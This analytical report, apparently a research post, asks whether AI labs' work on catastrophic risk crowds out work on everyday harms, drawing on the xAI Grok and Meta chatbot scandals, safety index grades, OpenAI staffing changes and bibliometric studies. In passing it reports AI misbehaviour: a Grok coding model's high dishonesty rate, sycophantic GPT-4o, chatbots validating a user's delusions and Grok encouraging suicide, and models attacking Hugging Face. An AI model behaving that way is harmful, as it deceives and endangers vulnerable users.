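On December 30, the day after the photo feature appeared, xAI (2025) updated its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The framework covers malicious use and loss of control. It focuses on catastrophic risk as California law defines it, which means mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

None of its tests or thresholds deals with sexual images. xAI has a general policy that its models should decline requests showing clear intent to commit a crime that could severely harm others. This policy could arguably apply to sexualised images of children, but xAI set no limit on how often Grok could fail to follow it.

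xAI also presented Grok's place on X as a safety advantage, because the company could watch public conversations and respond rapidly when risks appeared. The sexualised images appeared in exactly those public conversations, and it still took 11 days to put the feature behind a paywall. A lack of monitoring tools is therefore a poor explanation for the delay.

xAI's framework focuses on catastrophic risk, but it includes tests for one everyday harm, sycophancy, because xAI thinks a tendency to flatter or deceive users may make loss of control more likely. Undressing people in photographs has no such link to catastrophe, so nobody had a reason under the framework to test for it.

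xAI's rules on catastrophic risk were also weak. The previous version, which xAI (2025) published in August, had two numerical limits for releasing a model, and the December version kept both. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures models to lie.

A week after publishing the August version of its safety framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The company had also released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) noted.

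The number of people xAI employed on either kind of safety is not public. Experts who graded the company for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI did not answer the institute's survey for that edition, so it could have a team that outsiders can't see. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, also found xAI's work on everyday harm lacking. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age verification and failing content moderation.

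xAI had built filters that block narrow topics in biology and chemistry, so it could probably have built one for requests to undress people. With a very small staff, a few weeks spent on the first kind of filter might have delayed the second. But someone also decided to launch the photo feature, and to keep it running while complaints came in from around the world. Neither decision required engineers who were busy with weapons tests.

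xAI did not add sexual images to its framework after the scandal. The June 2026 version (xAI, 2026) lists four main areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI took these from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it had written the December version to comply with California law. Legal requirements on severe risks shaped both versions, but xAI was free to cover other risks as well.

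### Who approved Meta's chatbot rules?

Meta had far more detailed rules for everyday use. A 200-page internal document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, defined what its chatbots could say on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Reuters obtained the document and reported on it in August 2025.

One section of Meta's document allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with users who said they were children, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. A chatbot could call a child's body "a work of art" but could not describe sexual actions to a child during roleplay. The document also allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

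Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, according to the Reuters account carried by Global News. Responses the standards called "acceptable" were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. Standards like these set the outer limit of what a company tolerates, and the people who train the chatbot work within that limit.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. It said the passages had been included in error and conflicted with its broader policies. It later added rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

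In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office found the company's explanation hard to accept because Meta supposedly barred children from its platforms, yet its standards repeatedly used conversations with children as examples. A reviewer is also less likely to miss passages with worked examples and a deliberate distinction between romance and sex than a stray sentence.

Meta's failure was therefore different in kind from OpenAI's release of HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and more staff might have produced one in time. At Meta, several departments had reviewed the rule and wrongly approved it, so more reviewers or a larger budget might have changed nothing.

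Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published six months before the Reuters report, covered only catastrophic outcomes from hacking and from chemical and biological weapons. This focus was normal for the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies, including Meta and xAI. These policies centre on dangerous capabilities, which in this sense do not include editing a photograph or carrying on a romantic conversation. Both scandals came from what the companies allowed their products to do, so better tests of dangerous capabilities would not have prevented them.

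### Do labs that test for catastrophe neglect everyday harms?

If catastrophic-risk work generally crowds out work on everyday harms, labs that do well on one should tend to do badly on the other. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, publishes the most detailed grades for testing this. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected through June 3.

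Three of the index's six areas mainly concern catastrophic risk: risk assessment (tests for dangerous capabilities), safety frameworks (the labs' written rules) and existential safety (plans and research for controlling much more capable AI). The table averages the three letter grades using the index's numerical scale, on which a B is 3, a C is 2, a D is 1 and an F is 0.

| Lab | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Average of the three | Current harms |
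|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | 2.1 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | D+ | 2.0 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | D | 1.8 | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | 1.0 | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F | 0.6 | F |
| Z.ai | F | D- | F | 0.2 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | F | 0.2 | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | 0.0 | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | 0.0 | F |

Labs with better grades on catastrophic risk tend to have better grades on current harms. The correlation between the last two columns is 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. We would expect the opposite pattern if work on catastrophic risk crowded out work on current harms.

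But the correlation comes entirely from the gap between the three leading labs and the rest. Among the other six, it is about -0.1, which is close to zero. Meta and xAI score higher on catastrophic risk and lower on current harms than the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which fits the crowding-out pattern. Other differences could easily explain this. Meta and xAI put their chatbots on huge social networks, where failures spread quickly and reporters notice them, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud work under Chinese AI rules. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations.

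The grades for current harms are also a rough measure of everyday harm mitigation. They draw on public safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, military work and each company's record of incidents. One reviewer called this "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The Future of Life Institute agrees that benchmarks miss much of the harm, including self-harm and psychosis associated with AI. A good grade does not mean a lab has avoided such cases. Reviewers also cited lawsuits against OpenAI and Google, two of the three leaders, over deaths allegedly linked to chatbots.

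The grades probably make the two kinds of work look more closely related than they are. Labs that publish more give graders more to reward in every area, and an expert impressed by a company's tests for weapons risks may grade its other work more generously. Rich labs can also afford to do both kinds of work well.

xAI's failing grade on current harms is not independent evidence either, because the reviewers based it partly on the Grok images. Earlier editions avoid that problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in July, before either scandal became public, gave xAI an overall score of 1.23 and Meta 1.06, against 2.64 for Anthropic and 2.10 for OpenAI. The next edition appeared in early December, when Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, reported that few companies got any grade above a C. xAI ranked fourth overall in that edition and seventh in July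 2026. Both companies therefore had low overall scores before the public learned of these failures, though overall scores do not isolate their work on everyday harms.

The two scandals count against crowding out as a general explanation for everyday harms, because they show that labs can neglect ordinary users without having a large weapons-testing programme. xAI did little work on catastrophic risk and still let its users produce millions of sexualised images. Meta did somewhat more, but its reviewers had considered and approved the worst rule. The law has begun to treat these failures alike, whatever else a lab works on. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 based their consumer-protection claims on New Mexico's case against Meta.

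One kind of safety work could still crowd out the other at a lab that does well on both measures. A lab with 100 safety staff would probably get better grades in both areas than a lab with five, even if its leaders had just moved 20 people from preventing everyday harm to weapons testing.

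## How do labs divide staff, money and computing power between the two?

No major AI lab seems to publish its safety spending by type of risk, so outsiders can't compare what a lab spends on weapons tests with what it spends on protecting users in distress. They rely instead on promises, leaks, resignations and news of reorganisations, mostly about OpenAI. These sources point to cuts in both kinds of safety work, but give very little sign that labs moved resources from one to the other.

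### What financial filings disclose

Publicly traded companies have to publish their accounts, but US accounting rules don't require them to report safety as a separate cost. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta each report a single total for research and development. That total could include the salaries of a virologist who writes weapons tests, a psychologist who writes mental-health tests and an engineer who makes a chatbot faster.

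Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on October 26 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main findings from a close reading of the filing. They cover Anthropic's cash, cash flow and commitments to buy computing power, but not a safety budget. The filing could still contain one, but Mowshowitz writes mostly about AI and its risks, so he would have had good reason to mention it. He also thought Anthropic had played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

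Anthropic doesn't need to take money from weapons testing to pay for mental-health testing. Mowshowitz reports that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Hiring 100 more people to work on everyday harm, at an assumed $1 million each per year, would cost $100 million a year, less than 0.1% of its cash. If the two kinds of work compete there, it is more likely to be for experienced engineers, executives' time or chips. Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of computing power, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more.

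OpenAI's accounts will take longer to appear, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its own public offering in 2027.

### Ethics teams cut in 2022 and 2023

Critics who say AI companies neglect present harms point partly to a series of cuts that began before most labs had any formal testing for catastrophic risk. In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed about half its staff, including nearly everyone on a team that studied the ethics of its algorithms. That team had found, for example, that Twitter's automatic photo-cropping tool slightly favoured white faces.

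Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023, Platformer reported. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said its overall investment in such work was rising. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI products.

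Catastrophic-risk evaluation probably did not cause any of these cuts. Twitter did not build advanced AI models and was cutting costs everywhere. Meta published its first frontier safety framework more than a year after it broke up its team. The best evidence of motive comes from Microsoft. Platformer obtained a recording in which an executive told the ethics team, during the reorganisation, that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. The ethics team there lost people because the company was rushing to release products.

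Some of the people these companies moved may have continued their old work under a new manager. An engineer who tests a chatbot for bias is still useful after joining the team that builds it, but may find it harder to object to a launch that their own boss is responsible for.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

OpenAI made an unusually measurable promise when it set up its superalignment team in July 2023. It committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over the next four years. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes the pledge more broadly, as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for the team.

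That wording matters because labs' computing power grows fast. Suppose a lab has secured 100 units when it makes such a promise, and so owes its safety team 20. If it has 1,000 units four years later, it can keep the promise by giving the team the equivalent of 2% of its total.

OpenAI apparently fell short even of the narrower promise. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about their core priorities for some time. Later that month, people familiar with the team told the magazine that OpenAI had never met the commitment and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. OpenAI had already dissolved the team when Altman responded to Leike's resignation by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do.

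Leike's explanation, that safety had lost out to new products, fits better than Lawfare's tentative conclusion that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The company continued to test for weapons and hacking risks and later paused some training over them. A company might well keep the tests it needs for its next launch while giving too few resources to research that won't produce results for years.

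Other people who worked on the long-term dangers of AGI also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 remained. The figures are his own estimate, and he described people giving up one by one, not a planned cut. Meanwhile, OpenAI was hiring a finance chief and a product chief.

If OpenAI had been moving resources to everyday harm, its work on users' well-being should have expanded at about this time. That work did begin to grow, but from almost nothing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had never examined its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until the study of heavy users that autumn. That study is much too small to explain the loss of 14 people or the superalignment team's shortage of chips.

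OpenAI later closed two more teams concerned with advanced AI. In October 2024, it dissolved the AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the wider world were prepared for such systems. It dissolved the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026).

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and hacking. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining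 before its public offering.

OpenAI then denied the report, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

Both accounts describe specialists who work on separate risks, and OpenAI does not dispute that it divided responsibility this way. The accounts differ on whether those specialists are still a team. Constantin worries that no single team now has a full view of the risks. That could matter if, for instance, a model were just below the danger threshold in both biology and hacking, because someone who saw both results would want to investigate further. Jain can see all the results, but she has many other responsibilities.

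Neither account mentions anyone moving to work on everyday harm. The reorganisation could weaken catastrophic-risk evaluation without giving the other side anything.

It was also part of a wider change. Earlier in July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president. A merger like this could help both kinds of safety work, because safety staff can more easily influence how a model is trained when they share a department with the people training it. But it could also leave both kinds competing with capabilities research for the same manager's approval.

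### Who reads the disturbing chats?

Everyday harm work also has shortages. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

Such a group can quickly fall behind. Suppose a filter picks out a million worrying messages and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. Reading them all would take more than 8,300 hours, or over four years of full-time work for one person. A team of 20 would need about ten weeks. Someone in immediate danger can't wait that long, so the company has to rely on automatic systems to decide which messages are urgent. People may never see the messages that those systems rank too low.

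OpenAI has far more people reading users' chats for another purpose, which is to improve its models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents and real prompts to show that this was happening and that some of the chats were highly personal. OpenAI hired hundreds of contractors for the project, according to *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026).

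The comparison is imperfect because judging whether an answer is useful takes less training than deciding what to do about a suicidal user, and some of the contractors' work may make answers safer. But OpenAI could hire so many people to read chats for product development that it very likely could have found and afforded more safety reviewers. The company seems to have chosen to have few reviewers, and weapons testing did not force that choice.

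OpenAI has also hired psychiatrists and appointed an eight-person Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, according to the Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation first published by The Observer. The council can only advise. Its members opposed a planned "adult mode" that would have allowed pornographic conversations with ChatGPT, but OpenAI at first decided to release it anyway. One member told The Observer that the council dealt with staff who already recognised the problems, and that it had no idea what the rest of the company thought.

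In March 2026 OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely. Employees had objected that it did not fit the company's mission, and investors feared it would complicate sales to businesses and attract regulators. OpenAI said it had delayed the feature to focus on higher priorities, as part of a broader retreat from consumer projects. A change in commercial strategy therefore did more to stop the feature than the council's eight experts had, so counting them as eight more people working on everyday harm would overstate the council's influence.

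### Why safety staff have left

OpenAI has lost several people responsible for how it treats ordinary users. Andrea Vallone, whose research team worked on ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, left at the end of 2025 and joined Anthropic. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a vice-president for product policy who had opposed adult mode, according to The Wall Street Journal. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to any concern she had raised. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned the following month over advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that users had trusted the chatbot with an unprecedented record of their private thoughts, and compared OpenAI's direction to Facebook's.

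In August OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. She was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, though ethics is part of many other employees' jobs. When a company has only one such specialist, a single resignation can leave it without any dedicated ethics staff. A weapons-testing group with several specialists is much less likely to disappear that way.

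Catastrophic-risk work also lost people. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on keeping advanced models safe and under human control. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's claim that each had broken rules on handling sensitive information more than once. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny that they knowingly worked with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and say that Wang reported an email within minutes of opening it by accident. Their complaint concerns the freedom to raise safety problems and work with outside evaluators, and they do not accuse OpenAI of favouring another kind of safety work.

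In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, David Robinson wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", a criticism that applies to both kinds of safety work. Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). During three and a half years at the company, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models, which is at least one launch every three and a half months on average.

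Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system and strengthens the safeguards as problems emerge. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) reports that he thinks advanced AI needs precautions more like those in nuclear power and aviation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Good evidence supports this, including the two-week pause in August. But those decisions came after dangerous capabilities had appeared or a serious incident had occurred, and Robinson is asking for more care before problems appear.

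He wrote mostly about the growing danger from more capable models, but OpenAI used the same method with an everyday harm. It released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite its Model Behavior team's warning, then repaired it after users complained. A slower launch schedule would have given more time to the people testing for either kind of harm.

Departures are weak evidence about budgets, because people leave for many reasons and companies can replace them. Those who leave may also take their skills to another lab. Leike, who worked on catastrophic risk, joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI, and Vallone, who worked on everyday harms, later made the same move.

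### Why headcounts mislead

Little public data exists on Anthropic's safety staff, and staffing figures would be hard to interpret anyway because one person can work on both catastrophic risks and everyday harms. Mrinank Sharma, for example, led Anthropic's safeguards research until he resigned in February 2026. He had worked on defences against bioterrorism and on sycophancy, according to Intelligibberish. He had also studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that thousands of interactions a day distorted users' perception of reality. In his resignation letter he described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", but his worries extended to several crises besides AI, Tech Brew reported.

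The same problem applies to whole teams, especially those that build automatic classifiers. A team that detects requests for biological weapons has to collect examples, train a program on them, decide how suspicious a message must be to trigger an alert, and send alerts to reviewers. A team that detects suicidal users has to do the same.

Suppose a lab sets up a team of 12 to detect requests for weapons. Eight people build the general system and three specialise in biology. The last person adapts the system to recognise self-harm. Of every 100 alerts, two concern weapons and 98 concern self-harm. How many people work on each kind of risk depends on how we count:

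| Method of counting | Catastrophic risk | Everyday harm |
|---|---|---|
| By the team's official purpose | 12 | 0 |
| Specialists only | 3 | 1 |
| Shared work divided equally | 7 | 5 |
| Shared work divided by number of alerts | 3.2 | 8.8 |

Every row describes the same lab, but the share of the 12 people counted under everyday harm ranges from zero to almost three-quarters, depending on the method. None of these methods is clearly right. For instance, counting by alerts makes everyday harm work look large because distress is common, even if a single specialist has to write all the rules for handling it.

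Cuts and reorganizations can be equally misleading. If the lab dissolved this team, reporters would describe the loss of a biosecurity team, although users in crisis would lose protection too. If it moved the same 12 people to a new department with "well-being" in its name, everyday harm work would appear to have grown by 12 people, although nobody's job had changed.

Headcounts also leave out contractors, outside advisers and computing power. Even if the superalignment team had kept all its staff, it could have achieved less than a smaller group with enough chips. A mental-health team with plenty of chips may still lack clinicians to decide which replies are good.

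### Did one kind of work gain what the other lost?

Of the labs, Google has the timing that best fits the idea that work on catastrophic risk crowds out work on everyday harms. In January 2024 WIRED reported that Google had split up its Responsible Innovation team, which checked new projects against the company's ethical principles. Members of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team wrote that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024.

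However, Google moved much of the ethics team's work to its trust-and-safety department. The two teams were also in separate parts of a large company, so a post lost by one would not normally have gone to the other. Without evidence that the same executives made both decisions, or funded both from the same budget, the timing could easily be a coincidence.

The summer of 2026 is a better test, because the breach at Hugging Face suddenly increased the demand for catastrophic-risk work at OpenAI. If the two kinds of work draw on the same people, work on everyday harm should have suffered. Bakalar left that August, but a single resignation could have many causes. OpenAI still tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated mental-health conversations before releasing it in September, though the published results can't rule out that it would have done more of this testing without the breach.

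There is firmer evidence that the breach took staff time from other catastrophic-risk research. Korbak and Balesni, who both worked on ways to monitor models' reasoning, joined the investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, according to Korbak and colleagues. The investigation left Korbak and Balesni less time for research on preventing the next incident. Emergencies probably pull in people who do related work first, because they have the right skills.

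Nobody outside the labs knows how many people do each kind of work, so the models' behaviour is a useful, but indirect, check. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, tested how five chatbots responded as a conversation with a simulated vulnerable user became increasingly delusional. According to the Pulitzer Center article, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe, and responded better as the conversation grew more disturbing. GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 consistently validated the delusions. When the user brought up suicide, Grok encouraged it in four of five tests.

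Two labs that test heavily for catastrophic risks had the safest models, and xAI, which tests much less, had the least safe. But Google DeepMind also tests heavily, and its Gemini model told the user to hide his delusions from his psychiatrist. Google has since updated Gemini, and Nicholls thinks the new version is safer.

Comparing two OpenAI models is more informative than comparing companies with different products and budgets. Between the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, OpenAI's tests for biological and hacking risks became more demanding, yet the newer model handled delusional users much better. By then the company also faced lawsuits and public anger over mental-health cases, which gave it a strong reason to spend more on preventing such cases. Catastrophic-risk work may have slowed the improvement, but it did not prevent it.

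## What do research papers and safety reports show about labs' attention?

Labs keep most staffing figures private, but they publish research papers and issue a safety report with most major models. Several groups of researchers have sorted thousands of these documents by topic to see which risks get attention. They found hardly any work on emotional reliance, addiction or mental health. One group also found hardly any on biological weapons, although the labs clearly test for those, so published work doesn't reliably show what labs do.

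### What do companies publish about deployed products?

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly about language models, from January 2020 to March 2025. Using keywords and then a language model, they picked out 1,178 on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. The model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing, or ethics and bias.

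The companies' safety research increasingly focused on alignment and testing models before release. Their attention to bias declined, and Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academics still study it seriously.

These results mostly describe Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors. By that count, Google DeepMind had 969 papers on generative AI, Microsoft had 369, Meta and OpenAI had 64 each, and Anthropic had 62. Google DeepMind and Microsoft account for about 88% of the company papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that feature most in the debate over catastrophic risk, account for 8%.

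Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for terms linked to eight areas where deployed models could do harm. The percentages below are shares of all generative AI papers (1,527 from the companies and 3,578 from the universities, after the adjustment for authorship).

| Area | Company papers | Share | University papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
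| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Behaviour: sycophancy, persuasion, addictive features, reward hacking | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

Together, these areas make up about 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. Most generative AI papers have nothing to do with safety, so these areas' share of the companies' safety research would be more telling.

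Companies and universities differ little on behaviour, the row closest to everyday harm. None of the 22 papers covers addiction or relationships with chatbots. Universities have no chatbots to sell or prepare for launch, so commercial pressure and weapons testing inside the labs can't fully explain the neglect. They could still contribute if academics take their topics from industry.

The behaviour row is also a rough measure. It includes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, and many people study that because they worry about misalignment. The search terms leave out suicide, delusions and harassment. A paper on how chatbots answer suicidal users would count only if its title or abstract contained another search term, such as "clinician".

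Each paper could have only one category, so several papers on sycophancy and persuasion fell under alignment. Some of the growth in alignment research therefore comes from work on everyday harm.

Strauss and colleagues also count citations, and by that measure OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind look far more influential in safety research than any of the universities. But the data have large gaps. They include only an earlier version of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, and record no citations for it, although the paper has about 13,000. For comparison, they record 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's generative AI research.

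They blame commercial incentives and an ideology concerned with existential risk for the companies' choices. The second explanation is a form of crowding out, but they don't test either explanation.

### How rare is research on addiction and mental health?

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences for keywords related to chatbot addiction and deskilling. Deskilling happens when people lose an ability because they let AI do the task for them.

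Between 2022 and 2025, the number of generative AI papers at these conferences grew from about 900 to 9,000 a year, or from 15% to about half of all papers. The number of AI safety papers rose from about 600 to more than 2,000, or from 9% to 12%. Only ten of the roughly 18,000 papers published in 2025 dealt with cognitive or mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard found no papers on deskilling and two on addiction, including a 2023 paper about suggesting breaks to users.

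The search probably missed some papers. Sycophancy is not among the published keywords, even though Chalkidis and Søgaard consider it one of the causes of addiction. They also had too many conference papers to check the results by hand. Even if the search missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, the true figure for 2025 would be only about 100, or 0.6% of the total.

The two most common safety topics at the conferences were false information, and discrimination and hate speech. Malicious use, a category that combines weapons with hacking and child-abuse material, came third. False information was also the main topic at FAccT, the AI ethics conference. Weapons research therefore did not take the place of work on mental health, which was outnumbered mostly by research on other harms that AI already causes.

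Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for these priorities, and say that the list relies heavily on their own perceptions:

- Companies have to comply with laws on matters such as discrimination.
- Companies prefer safety work that makes products more trusted and pleasant to use.
- Some harms are easier to identify than others.
- Researchers choose problems on which they expect quick progress.
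- Academics follow the industry's agenda.

None of these reasons depends on catastrophic-risk evaluation taking resources away. The difficulty of identifying harm explains the neglect of addiction particularly well. A grader can often recognise hate speech in a single reply, but dependence on a chatbot may take weeks to develop, even if every reply looks fine on its own.

### Do safety papers study people, or catastrophes?

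Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined what their papers contain. It covers 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 by ten conferences, three of which are devoted to AI and society. A language model screened the titles and abstracts, then coded the likely candidates in more detail, identifying 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

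| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only about 17 safety papers in six years used evidence from deployed systems, and about 95% of ethics papers used none. Work on emotional reliance needs this evidence, because a benchmark can't show whether a person has stopped seeing friends. Strauss and colleagues emphasise that companies hold the records of how people use their products and seldom share them. Outside researchers may therefore be interested in deployed systems but have no data on them.

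Silva's classification of safety papers by topic is more surprising. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the subject of 761 papers. Another 422 are about red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and 398 are about alignment training. Only 28 papers in total deal mainly with biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, or ways to keep a misaligned model under control, and just one of those is about biological risk.

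These counts are a poor measure of effort because they miss work published outside conferences. OpenAI, Anthropic and SecureBio have described many tests of whether AI can help with biological weapons, but in their own reports, so almost none appear in the counts. Tests for emotional reliance could be undercounted for the same reason.

Silva defines ethics research as work on harms that AI causes to people and groups, and safety research as work on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. These definitions partly explain why 78% of ethics papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety papers. None of the 39 subtopics Silva lists for the two fields covers sycophancy, emotional reliance or suicide, so the study doesn't measure how much attention those get.

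The main subject of *Whose Safety?* is racism against Black people, and none of the safety papers names a Black community. Silva recognised that the definitions would affect this result too, because they classify most work on social bias as ethics. So the model also recorded the vocabulary used in each abstract, whichever field the paper belonged to. Of the 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others had found that filters for toxic language, a safety measure, harmed speakers of African American English.

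To check the classification, Silva ran a second language model on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper mentioned harm to people (Cohen's kappa 0.70). They agreed equally often on whether safety or ethics was central enough to include a paper, but the kappa was only 0.46 because most papers passed, so the models would often have agreed by chance. One of the study's authors then judged 131 disagreements and agreed with the main model in 96. This procedure wouldn't catch mistakes that both models made.

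### What do labs report when they release a model?

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports released with new models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. They scored each one in seven areas, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand what the evaluators did. The areas were bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

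Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. The method probably exaggerates this gap. Reuel and colleagues found outside evaluations by searching for each topic, so outsiders who published nothing on bias, for example, were left out, while developers who published nothing on it scored zero.

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Average of all seven areas |
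|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.29 | 1.43 | 0.29 |

Google's average was the highest among the 16 developers in the main comparison. A score of 2 means it usually gave concrete results but explained little about its methods. Anthropic's average was low in large part because it scored zero for environmental costs and working conditions. It scored slightly higher than OpenAI on sensitive content, which includes hate speech and violence.

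The scores show no consistent trade-off between catastrophic-risk work and reporting on social impact. Anthropic had the best grades for catastrophic-risk work in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, so its low social-impact average could suggest crowding out. But Mistral and Z.ai had very poor grades for catastrophic-risk work and reported even less than Anthropic about social impact, while Google did comparatively well on both. The social-impact scores also measure only how much detail a developer gave, so a thorough account of a bad test could score 3.

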